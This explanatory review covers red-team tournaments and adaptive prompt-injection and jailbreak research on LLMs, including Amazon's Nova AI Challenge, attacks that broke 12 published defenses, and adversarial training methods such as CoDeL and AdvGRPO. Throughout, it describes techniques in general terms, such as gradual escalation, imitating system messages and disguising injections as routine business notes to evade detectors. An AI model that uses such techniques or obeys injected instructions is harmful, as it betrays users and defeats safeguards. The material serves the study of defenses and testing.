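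In the third tournament, the top two defenders gave malicious help in only three and four of their 1,000 conversations, compared with 21 and 92 for the top two in the first tournament. The attacks that still worked on other defenders often began with harmless requests and introduced the malicious purpose over several messages.

Vulnerable code was harder to prevent. The Czech Technical University team, which came second among the defenders in the finals, wrote in *CTU's team AlquistCoder places second in Amazon Nova AI Challenge finals* that the hardest part of its work was stopping insecure answers to benign-looking requests. A filter that looks for malicious intent does little to stop these answers because the requests show no such intent.

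The scanner was also quite strict. The problem it flagged most often in the third tournament was a resource leak, where a program fails to release something it has opened, such as a file. It flagged 1,221 of these, slightly more than the 1,180 flaws that let an outsider run commands on the computer. Failing to set a time limit on a connection ranked fifth. These are genuine faults, but many are far less serious than helping someone write malware. Goyal and colleagues also acknowledge that such scanners sometimes flag safe code, and say that checking every result by hand would not have been feasible.

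### The best attacker improved while the others fell behind

The attack bots' overall success rate fell in the third tournament, even though the top-ranked bot's rate rose to its highest level. Leaving out technical failures, the top-ranked bot succeeded in 44% of its conversations in the first tournament, 37% in the second and 56% in the third. The other four bots averaged 28%, 31% and 16%.

By the third tournament, the gap was large against every defender. The figures below are computed from the published match-ups, again without technical failures.

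| Defender's rank in tournament 3 | Best attacker's success rate | Average of the other four |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.5% | 7.1% |
| 2 | 65.5% | 5.0% |
| 3 | 25.0% | 10.1% |
| 4 | 61.5% | 17.5% |
| 5 | 83.5% | 42.4% |

The three lowest-ranked attackers succeeded against the second-ranked defender in four of 600 conversations, but the best attacker succeeded in 131 of 200. If the defender had faced only the bottom three attackers, its builders could reasonably have thought it almost unbreakable.

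For most of the attackers, the patches seem to have generalized beyond the old messages. These bots could write new attacks, they had the same probing phase in the second and third tournaments, and their teams had an extra round of data to learn from, yet their success rate fell by almost half. It is possible, though, that the attackers became weaker for some other reason.

One possible reason is that some attackers were saving their best techniques for the finals, which would have made the defenders look stronger in the third tournament than they were. The organizers recommend holding tournaments more often so that teams have less incentive to hold back.

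The best attacker's result suggests the opposite. About 94% of its successes involved vulnerable code, and it accounted for 529 of the tournament's 1,039 successes of that kind. The defenders' patches had left a large weakness in this area, and one of the five attacking teams learned to exploit it reliably.

It is less clear whether this was displacement. Sahai and colleagues anonymized the teams and relabeled them in each table, so the winner of the third tournament could be a team that had won before or one that had come last. It may have switched to a new method after the patches or used an old one more skillfully. An increase from 37% to 56% is also more than displacement requires. The winner could have improved enough to do better against the old defenses too, but only a replay test could show whether it had.

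The median is fragile with only five attackers, and one defender's technical failures distort it. In the third tournament, the third-ranked attacker got credit for 72 successes against that defender, but 59 of these were technical failures. Excluding them changes the ranking, lowers the median score from 18.0 to about 14, and strengthens the contrast with the best attacker.

### What the defenders trained on

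Virginia Tech's team gives the most detailed account of how a defender turned failures into patches. Zeng, Dabas and colleagues (2025), in *Data is All You Need (Almost)*, collected every conversation in which their assistant had produced vulnerable code during the second tournament and in practice runs. They then tried to extract the methods behind the attacks:

1. Another LLM read each conversation and identified the flaw, the attacker's overall strategy and three basic skills that the attacker had used. This produced 983 skills.
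2. The team sorted the skills into seven groups by meaning, including deceptive wording, gradual escalation and splitting a request across messages.
3. For each failed conversation, the LLM wrote new ones that combined one of the original skills with two from other groups, and the original flaw with three others.
4. In the new conversations the assistant always answered with secure code. The team scanned this code and had the LLM repair it until the scanner found nothing.

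Recombining skills gives the model attacks that no opponent has used, which should make memorization less likely, but recombination can't supply a skill that no attacker has shown yet.

Failures from the contest made up a small part of the training data. Of the 117,308 examples in the final collection, 2,274 were patched failures or expansions of tournament results, and another 8,556 came from the recombined skills. Most of the rest were ordinary coding tasks or attacks that the team generated from lists of known flaws and attack techniques. The team also edited malicious requests just enough to make them harmless, so that the assistant would learn to respond to a request's intent and not just its vocabulary.

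Zeng and colleagues report that their Virginia Tech team ranked second in the first tournament and first in the second, so its results can also be traced from one to the next. Its assistant produced vulnerable code in 156 conversations in the first tournament and 152 in the second, roughly keeping pace with attackers who now had a probing phase. Malicious help fell from 92 conversations to 53, and utility rose from 91.9 to 100. The team's score rose from 53.6 to 79.2, but with the old utility it would have been about 56.5. The team built the recombined examples after the second tournament, too late to affect these results.

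Virginia Tech's team found that training only for secure code made its assistant worse at refusing malicious requests, and training only for refusals made the assistant's code less secure. The team noticed this tradeoff only late in development and responded by training a separate model for each problem and connecting the two.

The other defenders also relied heavily on synthetic data (examples written by LLMs). Carnegie Mellon's team used data from earlier tournaments to generate similar examples and built its own attack bot to find more. The team's paper, *Secure and Useful Models are Reasonable*, describes a module that reviews the assistant's code and fixes flaws. The module was trained with rewards based on a scanner's verdict. The paper reports a defense success rate of 86.6%, equal to the highest in the second tournament. *SecureLion*, by Columbia's team, describes a chain of components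 that judge the user's intent, write an answer, check it and repair the code. The team used its own tests to guide development.

*AlquistCoder*, by Kobza, Černý and colleagues, presents the Czech Technical University system. According to Sahai and colleagues, the system classified each request as benign, malicious or borderline, changed its instructions accordingly, and tried once to rewrite an answer that looked unsafe. The University of Illinois team trained its model to reason about safety before answering, and hired outside attackers to test it.

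At least two teams, Virginia Tech and Carnegie Mellon, used CodeGuru's results to build their training data or rewards, and the contest also used CodeGuru to determine which code counted as vulnerable. Some of their improvement may therefore have come from learning to write code that CodeGuru doesn't flag. A different scanner or a human reviewer might find flaws that CodeGuru missed.

### Attackers learned from the rounds too

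The attack teams had the same data and used it in similar ways. The University of Texas at Dallas team trained a stand-in for the defenders on conversations from earlier tournaments, to test attacks without using up real attempts. The team from the University of California, Davis kept a library of strategies, each summarizing a failed conversation and a successful one. During a match, its bot looked up the strategy closest to the current conversation and used it to revise the attack.

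Other bots adapted during the tournament. NOVA University's bot used a planner that tracked how well each kind of attack was doing. It mostly chose the successful kinds but kept retrying neglected ones, in case they worked better than early results had suggested. Purdue's bot looked for borderline requests on which several judge models disagreed. When an assistant refused, the bot asked for its reasons and aimed the next attempt at a weakness in them. Defenders that had added explicit reasoning to make their models safer were therefore giving this bot more reasoning to search for weaknesses.

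From the second tournament on, these bots could also learn from the probing phase. The defenses may therefore have improved even though the success rate stayed flat between the first two tournaments, but the published results don't separate the effect of probing from the effect of the patches.

### Did the defenders become steadily safer?

Sahai and colleagues conclude that the defenders became "consistently safer with each tournament" because they grew resistant to attacks like those they had already seen. The published rates don't support the claim of consistent improvement. The mean defense success rate fell from 68.8% to 67.3%, then rose to 73.2%, and the highest rate fell each time. The defender that blocked 90.1% of attacks in the first tournament must have done worse in the second, when nobody blocked more than 86.6%. Only the scores adjusted for utility improved steadily, and much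 of that improvement was unrelated to attacks.

The second half of the claim, that the new defenses resist familiar attacks, is more plausible. The organizers read through the conversations from the second tournament and found that simple attacks that had worked before now often failed. Malicious help also nearly disappeared from the best defenders' conversations, which fits the claim. Replaying old attacks against the new defenses would have tested it directly, but no such test appears in the organizers' results or in their summaries of the ten teams' methods. The organizers could have run one, since they had stored all the conversations and the teams ran their defenses as online services.

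These conversations would be harder to replay than single emails because an attack bot chooses each message in response to the assistant's last answer. A recorded conversation may stop making sense once a patched assistant answers differently. Saving the bots and running them against later defenders would be better. To test whether the patched assistants had memorized particular attacks, the organizers would also have needed to withhold some conversations from the defenders, who were free to train on all of them.

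Teams' rankings changed a lot between tournaments. The organizers think this was because defenders trained most on the attackers that had beaten them most often. Those attackers then did worse in the next tournament. If this explanation is right, the patches were partly specific to the attackers that prompted them. A patch that worked equally well on every kind of attack would have lowered every attacker's success rate without changing their rankings so much.

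Goyal and colleagues provide some evidence that training on the tournament data helps outside the contest. They used it to train Mistral 7B Instruct, a public model that hadn't taken part, and tested it on two existing sets of security questions. Secure code generation improved by 18.5% on one set, and performance on the other, which deals with help for cyberattacks, improved by 29.4%. Those questions didn't come from the tournaments, so the model had learned more than how to handle the tournament conversations. However, both sets were static, so nobody adapted the questions to the newly trained model, as the best attacker in the third tournament could do with its opponents.

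The finals could have shown whether defenders had patched the weakness this attacker found. Four teams from each side played another tournament, and then eight human experts, working in pairs, attacked the assistants. SiliconANGLE's *Amazon Nova AI Challenge highlights secure AI development under real attack scenarios* (2025) named the University of Illinois team as the winning defender and Purdue's as the winning attacker. Sahai and colleagues give no success rates for the finals, so the published figures end when the best attacker was furthest ahead.

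### The 2026 edition

Amazon changed the task for the second challenge. Under its official 2026 rules, the assistants are agents that modify complete web applications over several steps. Each tournament has a build phase, in which simulated users ask the assistants for changes, and a validation phase, in which attack bots search the finished applications for weaknesses and try to exploit them. A successful exploit is better evidence of danger than a scanner's warning.

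The rules also now assign defenders to build simulated malicious users to test one another's assistants, and attackers to build simulated harmless users who request ordinary changes. In 2025, the organizers struggled to keep their utility tests up to date with the attacks, and they recommended giving the attackers some of that responsibility.

The contest was also longer. Fetzer (2026), in *IST, engineering students competing in global Amazon Nova AI Challenge*, describes a schedule of six tournament rounds from March through August and a final in September. That schedule would give defenders twice as many rounds before the final as in 2025. Amazon planned to announce the winners in October 2026 but appears to have published no results by early December.

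## How attackers adapt to a patched defense

Amazon's published results don't show how the best attack bot got past the patched assistants. Nasr and colleagues explain more fully how attackers get around a particular defense. In October 2025 they published attacks on 12 defenses, and the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero. Many had built their defenses from examples of known attacks, which makes those defenses much like patches made after a first round.

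### The attack loop and its four forms

An adaptive attacker repeats four steps:

1. Propose: write one or more candidate attacks.
2. Score: run each candidate against the defended system and rate how close it came to succeeding.
3. Select: keep the most promising candidates.
4. Update: use the results to write better candidates next time.

The scoring step has to measure more than whether each attempt succeeded. When every early attempt fails, near misses and hopeless attempts get the same score, and the attacker can only guess at random. In their search attack, Nasr and colleagues therefore had a second LLM rate each attempt from 1 to 10, and also gave the attacker the defended system's output.

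A gradient attack, one of the loop's four forms, requires full access to the model's internals. It calculates which token changes would make the attacker's chosen output more likely, tries the best of them and repeats. Nasr and colleagues used it against only one defense and consider it unreliable, since small changes in wording can shift a model's behavior unpredictably. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) compared a gradient attack with a search attack on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The gradient attack succeeded in 24.1% of runs and the search attack in 45.2%. Attacks optimized on small open models also failed to transfer to OpenAI's GPT-5, so attackers of a closed model may need to develop their attacks on that model.

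In a reinforcement learning attack, the attacker is an LLM trained to produce more of the kinds of writing that scored well in earlier tries. Nasr and colleagues gave theirs five tries per session, showed it the system's response and a score after each try, and ran 32 sessions for each example. They also gave it the methods section of the paper describing the defense. Against one defense, the attacker failed almost completely at first, then found a few partial successes and quickly refined them.

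A search attack improves a pool of candidate attacks without changing the attacker's model. An LLM writes variations on earlier attempts, and the program keeps the best candidate of each length and degree of novelty so that the pool doesn't fill with near-copies. Human attackers follow the same steps by hand. In Nasr and colleagues' contest, participants could see the assistant's reasoning and actions after each submission. Shorter attacks scored higher, so participants had a reason to keep experimenting after their first success.

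### Results for the 12 defenses

Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to work on each defense. For prompt injection they mostly used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an assistant handles simulated office, travel and messaging tasks. They ran the search on 80 of its tasks, with up to 800 attempts at each, and counted a task as broken if any attempt succeeded. The search results below are for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, except those for Meta SecAlign, a defense that is itself a model.

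| Defense | How it works | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text | Search | 99% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Search | 95% |
| RPO | Adds a prompt optimized against known jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to separate instructions from data | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
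| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to prefer answers that ignore injections | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI | Detector | Search | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Detector | Search | 94% |
| Model Armor | Detector | Search | 90% |
| PIGuard | Detector | Search | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether an input stops a model from repeating a secret | Reinforcement learning | Over 80% (accuracy on the attacker's task) |
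| MELON | Runs the task again without the user's request and compares the actions | Search | 89% |

The rates come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the defenses. PIGuard did best among the detectors, but it was also one of two detectors that nearly halved Gemini's utility, so some of its success may come from blocking too much.

Nasr and colleagues noticed no strategy in the search results that was completely new to the literature or the internet. One common kind of attack presents the attacker's task as something the assistant must do before it can finish the user's. Another imitates messages from the system itself, which is how the reinforcement learning attacker usually beat models trained on earlier attacks. The defenses had stopped particular versions of these methods, and the loop found others.

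Zhan and colleagues had seen similar failures on a smaller scale in 2025. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that they bypassed all eight injection defenses they tested, each more than half the time.

### People against the automated search

The contest offered $20,000 in prizes across 40 challenges. People beat the search by 100% to 69%, but the comparison favors them because up to several hundred people worked on each of the 29 combinations of task, model and defense, while the search got a single run. Only three participants attempted all 29, and the search did better than two of them.

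Nasr and colleagues write that participants beat every challenge, but their tables list a success rate of 0.0% for three combinations of defense and model, including MELON with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rates may have been small enough to round down to zero, or the tables may cover a slightly different set of challenges.

Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average success rate per submission rose from 28.8% without a defense to 43.7% with Spotlighting on the same task. Attackers may have practiced on the undefended version first, or more skilled people may have attempted the defended one. Spotlighting itself probably didn't help them. With MELON, on a different task, the rate fell from 2.7% to 0.3%. MELON seems to have stopped most human attempts, but participants still produced 69 successful attacks.

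### Why static tests mislead

Nasr and colleagues also ran AgentDojo's standard static attack on the same systems, so the static and adaptive tests can be compared.

| System | Static attack | Adaptive search | Median attempts to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 |
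| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| Meta SecAlign (Llama 3.3 70B after training) | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| Meta SecAlign with Spotlighting | 1% | 99% | 37 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |

The medians leave out tasks that the search never broke.

Meta SecAlign is the clearest case because the table also includes the model its developers started from. Their training cut the static attack's success rate from 35% to 5% (they had reported about 2% in their own test), but the adaptive attack's rate fell only from 100% to 96%. The training did little more than make attackers switch methods, although they needed 37 attempts against the trained model instead of 14.

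Spotlighting's result of about 1% on the static attack needs a similar correction, because Spotlighting was added to Meta SecAlign, which had already reduced the attack's success rate to 5%. On Gemini, Spotlighting made almost no difference to either kind of attack.

The static attack succeeded on 0% of tasks against GPT-5 Mini, which had no added defense, but the search succeeded on 75%. A static list contains attacks that worked on some earlier system, and developers can study it or train on it before the test, so a good score may mean only that the model resists old attacks.

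The GPT-5 Mini results also suggest that some weak defenses work better on a stronger model. Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompting defenses offer no improvement over an undefended model, but Spotlighting lowered the success rate of adaptive attacks on GPT-5 Mini by 28 points. With 80 tasks, the margin of error on that difference is about 14 points. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger attack budget would break GPT-5 Mini with any of the defenses, but they didn't test this.

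Even an adaptive test can make a defense look stronger than it is if the attacker is weak. In *SecOPD*, Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026) applied Meta SecAlign's training to a newer model, Qwen3.6-27B, and tested it on a benchmark of simple instructions. Static attacks succeeded on 28.9% of examples and a basic adaptive attack on only 5.5%. PISmith, which trains a new attacker model against each defense, succeeded on 94.0% when it had ten tries per example.

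### What a model learns from a fixed set of attacks

Training rewards a model for giving the right answer on the examples it sees. If all the attacks in those examples share some wording, format or position, the model can do well by reacting to that feature, without working out whether the user wanted the action. An attacker can then change the feature and pursue the same goal.

The developers of SecAlign, Meta SecAlign's predecessor, always put the training injections at the end of the untrusted text. According to *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, even when it was the user's own request, and sometimes returned nothing at all. To test this effect, the researchers trained one model with injections only at the end and another with injections at either end. The first completed 15.5% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks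 and the second 84.5%. The first also blocked every static AgentDojo attack, so it would have looked better on a test that measured only attack success.

Using an adaptive attacker to generate the training examples doesn't necessarily solve this. An attacker rewarded only for success will find one method that works and repeat it with small changes. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B on attacks from a reinforcement learning attacker and found that the attacks clustered around two templates. The success rate of one family of attacks that the model hadn't seen rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

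He and colleagues present this as a failure to generalize, but their other results show that the training generalized partly. Across all five unseen families, the average attack success rate fell from 33.3% to 19.6%. An adaptive search on 40 tasks succeeded 40.0% of the time, down from 57.5%. However, the model also completed fewer ordinary tasks after the training (49.5%, down from 61.9%).

They then added reasoning to the training examples, so that before each action the model checked whether the action followed from the user's request. The average for unseen families fell to 4.2% and the search's success rate to 27.5%. The user's request is a better thing to check because an attacker can keep rewording an email but can't change what the user asked for. In some of the remaining successful attacks on their finished system, the model correctly described an instruction as untrusted but still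 carried it out.

### Why detectors miss ordinary business text

Detection is a harder version of the same problem because the detector often receives only the untrusted text. The attacker wants text that causes the same action but gets a lower suspicion score. Developers train detectors on known injections, which tend to contain commands and attempts to override earlier instructions. The attacker can remove these features and describe the action as a routine part of the work.

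Nasr and colleagues found that many successful attacks on detectors read like notes about company procedure, with no obvious sign of harm and no clear attempt to override the user. Whether such a sentence is an attack may depend on who wrote it and what the user asked for, so a detector that flagged all of them would also flag a lot of normal office correspondence. Combining several detectors didn't solve the problem in Nasr and colleagues' tests, because an attack that looks like ordinary work can get past all of them.

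### The precedent in image recognition

The same thing had already happened with image classifiers. An attacker can alter an image slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. Developers published many defenses that withstood the attacks known at the time, but other researchers then broke them with variants of simple attacks. Nasr et al. cite examples including Athalye et al. (2018) and Tramèr et al. (2020).

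Training classifiers on fixed sets of altered images also failed to make them robust. Classifiers became meaningfully robust only when developers generated new attacks against them during training, and then only to those kinds of attack.

Algorithms that needed little compute could break most image defenses more reliably than any person could, so developers of those defenses had a demanding test that anyone could run. Automated attacks on LLMs were slower and less reliable in 2025, which may be one reason LLM developers went back to testing against static lists of attacks.

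### Objections to these tests

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with a lot of computing power, but real attackers have limited budgets, so a defense that makes attacks too expensive may be good enough. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Risk Under Pressure* that tests should measure how much computation an attack requires as well as how often it works, as other fields of computer security do.

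Their measurements of jailbreaks show why this helps defenders less than it might seem. They measured the computation needed to succeed on half of a set of harmful requests against Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. A gradient attack needed about 20 times as much computation against the larger model, but ready-made jailbreak templates needed only 2.8 times as much, so an attacker who wants to save computation will use the templates.

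Breaking most of the 12 defenses didn't take a huge amount of computation. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search took a median of 14 to 46 attempts to succeed, depending on the defense. Nasr and colleagues accept that a defense could be secure because breaking it takes more computation than anyone has, but they don't consider a defense secure if a cluster of ordinary processors can break it in a day.

A second objection is that the search received each detector's confidence score, while someone emailing a stranger's assistant would normally see nothing. The scores probably made the search more efficient. However, PromptGuard and Protect AI's detector are public, so an attacker can practice on a private copy and get the same scores. Contest participants also beat detectors with less information, though they could watch the assistant work and try again.

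Hiding information about a defense helps somewhat. The search broke 76% of tasks defended by MELON on Llama 3.3 70B when the attacker knew nothing about the defense, and 95% when it knew the design. Security researchers usually assume that a defense's design will leak. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) therefore gives the attacker a defense's prompts and decision rules, but not its internal weights.

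The third objection is that most of the 12 defenses were research prototypes, while companies combine several layers of defense and keep updating them. Model Armor, a commercial Google service, did no better than the prototypes. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an adaptive attacker that extracted every planted secret from Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 within ten rounds, with the models' default safety settings on. Still, neither result shows how a complete product holds up after years of patching.

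### Newer defenses under the same attack

In a 2026 revision of their paper, Meta SecAlign's developers, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, acknowledge that their model "remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks" and cite Nasr and colleagues' search as one such attack. Two of the developers, Sizhe Chen and David Wagner, then worked on new defenses and tested them against strong adaptive attackers, which amounts to another round.

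One of these defenses is SecOPD, by Peng and colleagues. During training, the model answers a request whose data contains an injection. A frozen copy of the original model sees the same request without the injection and rates every token of the answer. The rating for token t is

A(t) = log p₀(t | clean input) − log p(t | attacked input)

where p₀ is the probability the frozen copy gives the token and p is the probability the model in training gives it. Tokens that serve the user's request score well. Tokens that follow the injection score badly, because the frozen copy has no reason to expect them. The model therefore learns to answer as if the injection were absent. Earlier methods judged only whole answers, which works poorly when an answer does both the user's task and the attacker's.

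PISmith succeeded on 9.0% of examples against SecOPD, down from 94.0% against Meta SecAlign. Peng and colleagues started from the same 19,000-item dataset for both defenses and used mostly simple, fixed injections. Training on fixed attacks can therefore generalize much better than Nasr and colleagues' results suggest, if the training signal is closer to the outcome the defender wants.

In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) make a similar change to the training objective and also generate strong attacks during training. They ran Nasr and colleagues' attack on AgentDojo with 800 attempts per task. The attack succeeded on 78.8% of tasks against a Qwen model trained with Meta SecAlign's method and on 8.8% against the same model trained with SecPO, with no noticeable loss of utility. This counts as generalization as defined here because the attacker could write new attacks for each defense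 and had the same budget against both. But the attack method was a year old by then, and a new method designed to defeat SecPO might succeed more often.

He et al. report that six adaptive attacks on their finished system, tested on Qwen3-4B, succeeded 2.9% of the time on average, and the most effective one succeeded 7.5% of the time. These results are harder to interpret because the test had only 40 tasks, so 7.5% is three tasks, and the same attacks averaged only 32.1% against the model with no defense. They averaged 12.5% against Meta SecAlign, far below the 96% that Nasr et al. recorded. The models differ, but the attackers were probably weaker too.

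Attackers have also improved. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, tested current models against a swarm of 16 LLM agents that work in eight teams, share notes and can see one another's best attempts. In each of 100 tasks, the swarm tried to make the model take a harmless action unrelated to the user's request. This tests whether a model follows instructions from the wrong source, separately from whether it recognizes danger. With up to 320 attempts per task, the swarm succeeded on 34% of tasks against Gemini 4 Argon and at least 90% against every other model tested. Google's outer layers of defense were off. In a separate trial on an older Gemini model with those layers on, a version of the attack succeeded on six of 80 AgentDojo tasks, with up to 25 attempts per task.

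The outcome depended heavily on which model ran the swarm. Within 150 attempts per task, three weaker Gemini models broke no tasks on Gemini 4 Argon, while Argon broke 13% when it attacked itself. If Kurakin and colleagues had used only the weaker attackers, Argon would have looked perfectly robust.

They also note that human attacks from a large public contest now succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models. These are replays of attacks that people wrote for other models, so the figure is weak evidence of what the same people could do against Argon with time to adapt.

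The swarm did better still when it could learn from earlier tasks. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, with no strategies prepared in advance, it broke 65% of tasks within 150 attempts each. When it added every successful strategy to a shared list and used that list on later tasks, it broke 95%.

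## Training attacker and defender together

SecPO generated new attacks throughout training, and the resulting model held up well against a strong search for attacks. Other groups train the attacker too, so that it has to adapt each time the defender improves. In effect, they run many rounds of the game automatically before anyone uses the defense.

### The min-max objective

Robust optimization expresses this game as a single mathematical problem. Let θ stand for the model's adjustable parameters, x for a task, and A for the set of attacks the attacker could use. The loss L(θ, x, a) is a number that is high when attack a succeeds on task x. The developer tries to

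minimize over θ: average over x of [ maximum over a in A of L(θ, x, a) ]

The attacker solves the inner problem, a maximization, by finding the attack that does the most damage on each task while the model is held fixed. The defender solves the outer problem by adjusting the model's parameters to reduce that worst-case damage. The worst attack can change whenever the model changes, so the developer has to solve the inner problem again after every update.

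Training on collected attacks removes the inner problem:

minimize over θ: average over i of L(θ, xᵢ, aᵢ)

Each aᵢ may have been a strong attack on some earlier model, but it stays fixed while θ changes. Once the model resists it, further training on it has little effect. Amazon's tournament teams mostly solved this easier problem when they trained on conversations from earlier rounds.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible attacks of 100 tokens. Developers use a search or a trained attacker and take the strongest attack it finds, which may be much weaker than the strongest possible attack. A low loss during training can therefore mean either that the defender is strong or that the attacker is weak.

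The objective also needs a term for utility, to rule out a model that refuses every request.

### CoDeL, one round at a time

In *CODEL*, Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) describe a system that trains an assistant to resist indirect prompt injection. They first rewrote 48 AgentDojo attacks so that the harmful action came several steps later and looked like part of the job. They kept the attacker's goal, the position of the injection and the misused tool the same. The attacks' success rates per task rose from 6.2% to 20.8% against Meta-SecAlign, from 14.6% to 33.3% against the detector PIGuard, and from 8.3% to 54.2% against TSGuard, which checks each action an assistant proposes.

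CoDeL therefore looks for attacks that take effect late. Each round has four steps:

1. **Search.** For each task, an attacker LLM builds a tree of choices: when the injection appears, what method it uses and what it says. The program selects 15 attacks.
2. **Run.** The current defender attempts the task with each attack in place. A judge LLM compares the result with a clean run and identifies the turn at which the defender first left the user's task.
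3. **Score.** The program records the result on every branch that led to the attack.
4. **Update.** The defender responds eight times to each selected situation, and reinforcement learning makes the better responses more likely. By default, a quarter of the situations contain no attack.

The first round uses a simpler update, in which the defender imitates good examples. Some of these examples are successful attacks that the developers rewrote so that the assistant declines the injection and finishes the user's task. Training lasts at most 12 rounds.

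The search method, Monte Carlo tree search, chooses the branch with the highest value of

(successes / tries) × delay + 1.414 × √(ln(parent's tries) / tries)

The delay is the average time between the injection and the first harmful departure, on a scale from 0 to 1. The first term is larger for attacks that work and take effect late. The second is larger for branches that the search has explored less, so the attacker doesn't settle on one method too soon.

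The defender gets +2 points for ignoring or refusing an injection and −8 for obeying it. It also gets +1.2 for advancing the user's task and −2.5 for wasting a turn. These numbers determine how suspicious it should be. Suppose an instruction has probability p of being an attack. Acting on it earns 3.2 points if it is harmless and −10.5 if it is an attack, while stopping earns −0.5 in both cases. The two choices are equally good when

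3.2(1 − p) − 10.5p = −0.5

which gives p ≈ 0.27. A defender that had learned these rewards perfectly would stop whenever it thought an attack was more likely than that. Raising the penalty for obeying from 8 points to 12 would lower the threshold to 21%, and the assistant would refuse more harmless instructions.

A full run took about 14 hours on eight A100 processors, and the attacker LLM cost about $20. Many rounds of hardening are therefore affordable, at least for a model with seven or eight billion parameters.

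### CoDeL against new attacks

CoDeL cut the success rate of AgentDojo's ordinary attacks against Qwen2.5-7B from 36.4% of tasks to 4.2%. The model's utility without attacks rose from 63.2% to 77.9%.

Most of the gain didn't depend on the attacker's learning. The imitation stage alone brought the attack success rate down to 14.4%, and a version trained against a fixed set of attacks reached 9.7%. On the test, attacks succeeded more than twice as often against the fixed-set version as against the full system, even though the fixed-set version had looked better during training. By the last training round, none of the fixed attacks worked, while the full system's attacker still succeeded 3.2% of the time. This is what one would expect if the fixed-set version had mainly solved the easier of the two problems above.

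Yang and colleagues also tested CoDeL on two benchmarks, AutoDojo and ASPI, that adapt their injections to the defense. They did not train CoDeL further before these tests.

| Defense | AutoDojo | ASPI |
|---|---|---|
| CoDeL | 8.1% | 12.4% |
| Meta-SecAlign, the strongest comparison | 18.9% | 17.5% |

These results suggest that CoDeL generalizes somewhat, though its advantage is much smaller on ASPI. Both benchmarks are built on AgentDojo, which CoDeL was trained on, and Yang and colleagues don't state the attackers' budget. They also left SecOPD out of this comparison. Their retrained SecOPD had nearly matched CoDeL on the ordinary attacks, at 4.6%, but its utility was only 27.3%.

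In another experiment, Yang and colleagues froze the defender and let the attacker keep searching. The attacker's success rate rose from 27.3% to 66.2%, or to about 51% if the search ignored delay. They don't say which version of the defender they froze, but it probably hadn't been through joint training yet, so the rise is unlikely to show a hardened defense collapsing. In joint training, the attacker's success rate fell from 29.4% at the start to 3.2% at the end, and the frozen defender's initial 27.3% is close to the starting rate.

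They saved 132 attack scenarios from this run as a new benchmark, and CoDeL resisted them better than the other defenses they tested. This test replayed attacks developed against a different defender. They report no new attack search against the final defender, so we don't know how far its 4.2% would rise under one.

### AdvGRPO and EvoDefense

AdvGRPO applies joint training to jailbreaks. In this system, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, update two separate models in turn. The attacker learns for ten steps while the defender stays fixed, and then they swap. An LLM judge gives each answer to a harmful request a score J between 0 and 1 for how fully it complies, and each answer to a harmless request a score H for helpfulness. The defender tries to maximize

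average over harmful requests of (1 − J) + average over harmless requests of H

The attacker's reward increases with J, so the two models push the first term in opposite directions. The attacker also gets a score for the quality of its message, so it can still learn when every attack fails.

When both models start untrained, the defender wins too easily, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than discovering strong ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore train the attacker alone first. Their results for Qwen2.5-7B also show that a larger attacker produced a safer defender. The first four rows give the success rate per prompt.

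| Test | Original model | Trained with 7B attacker | Trained with 14B attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 18.8% | 8.1% | 4.7% |
| WildGuardTest | 23.7% | 2.0% | 1.7% |
| WildJailbreak | 85.9% | 31.7% | 21.2% |
| DAN ("Do Anything Now" jailbreaks) | 39.3% | 25.7% | 24.0% |
| Harmless WildJailbreak prompts answered | 99.2% | 95.6% | 88.8% |

The defender trained against the larger attacker was safer, but it refused about one in nine harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. It also remained fairly weak against the DAN jailbreaks. Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect this is because their attacker kept reusing a few ways of framing a request. Two techniques meant to preserve variety didn't fix the problem. The defender had practiced against only a small part of A. All four safety tests used static attacks.

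A similar system, AdvGame, did face new searches after training. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) reports that two search attacks, PAIR and TAP, succeeded on 7.2% and 10.0% of requests, compared with 45.0% and 48.8% for the original model. A gradient attack called GCG succeeded on 25.3%, down from 61.6%. The defense focused mainly on readable prompts like those PAIR and TAP write, and the defender improved less against GCG, whose attacks usually contain strings of gibberish.

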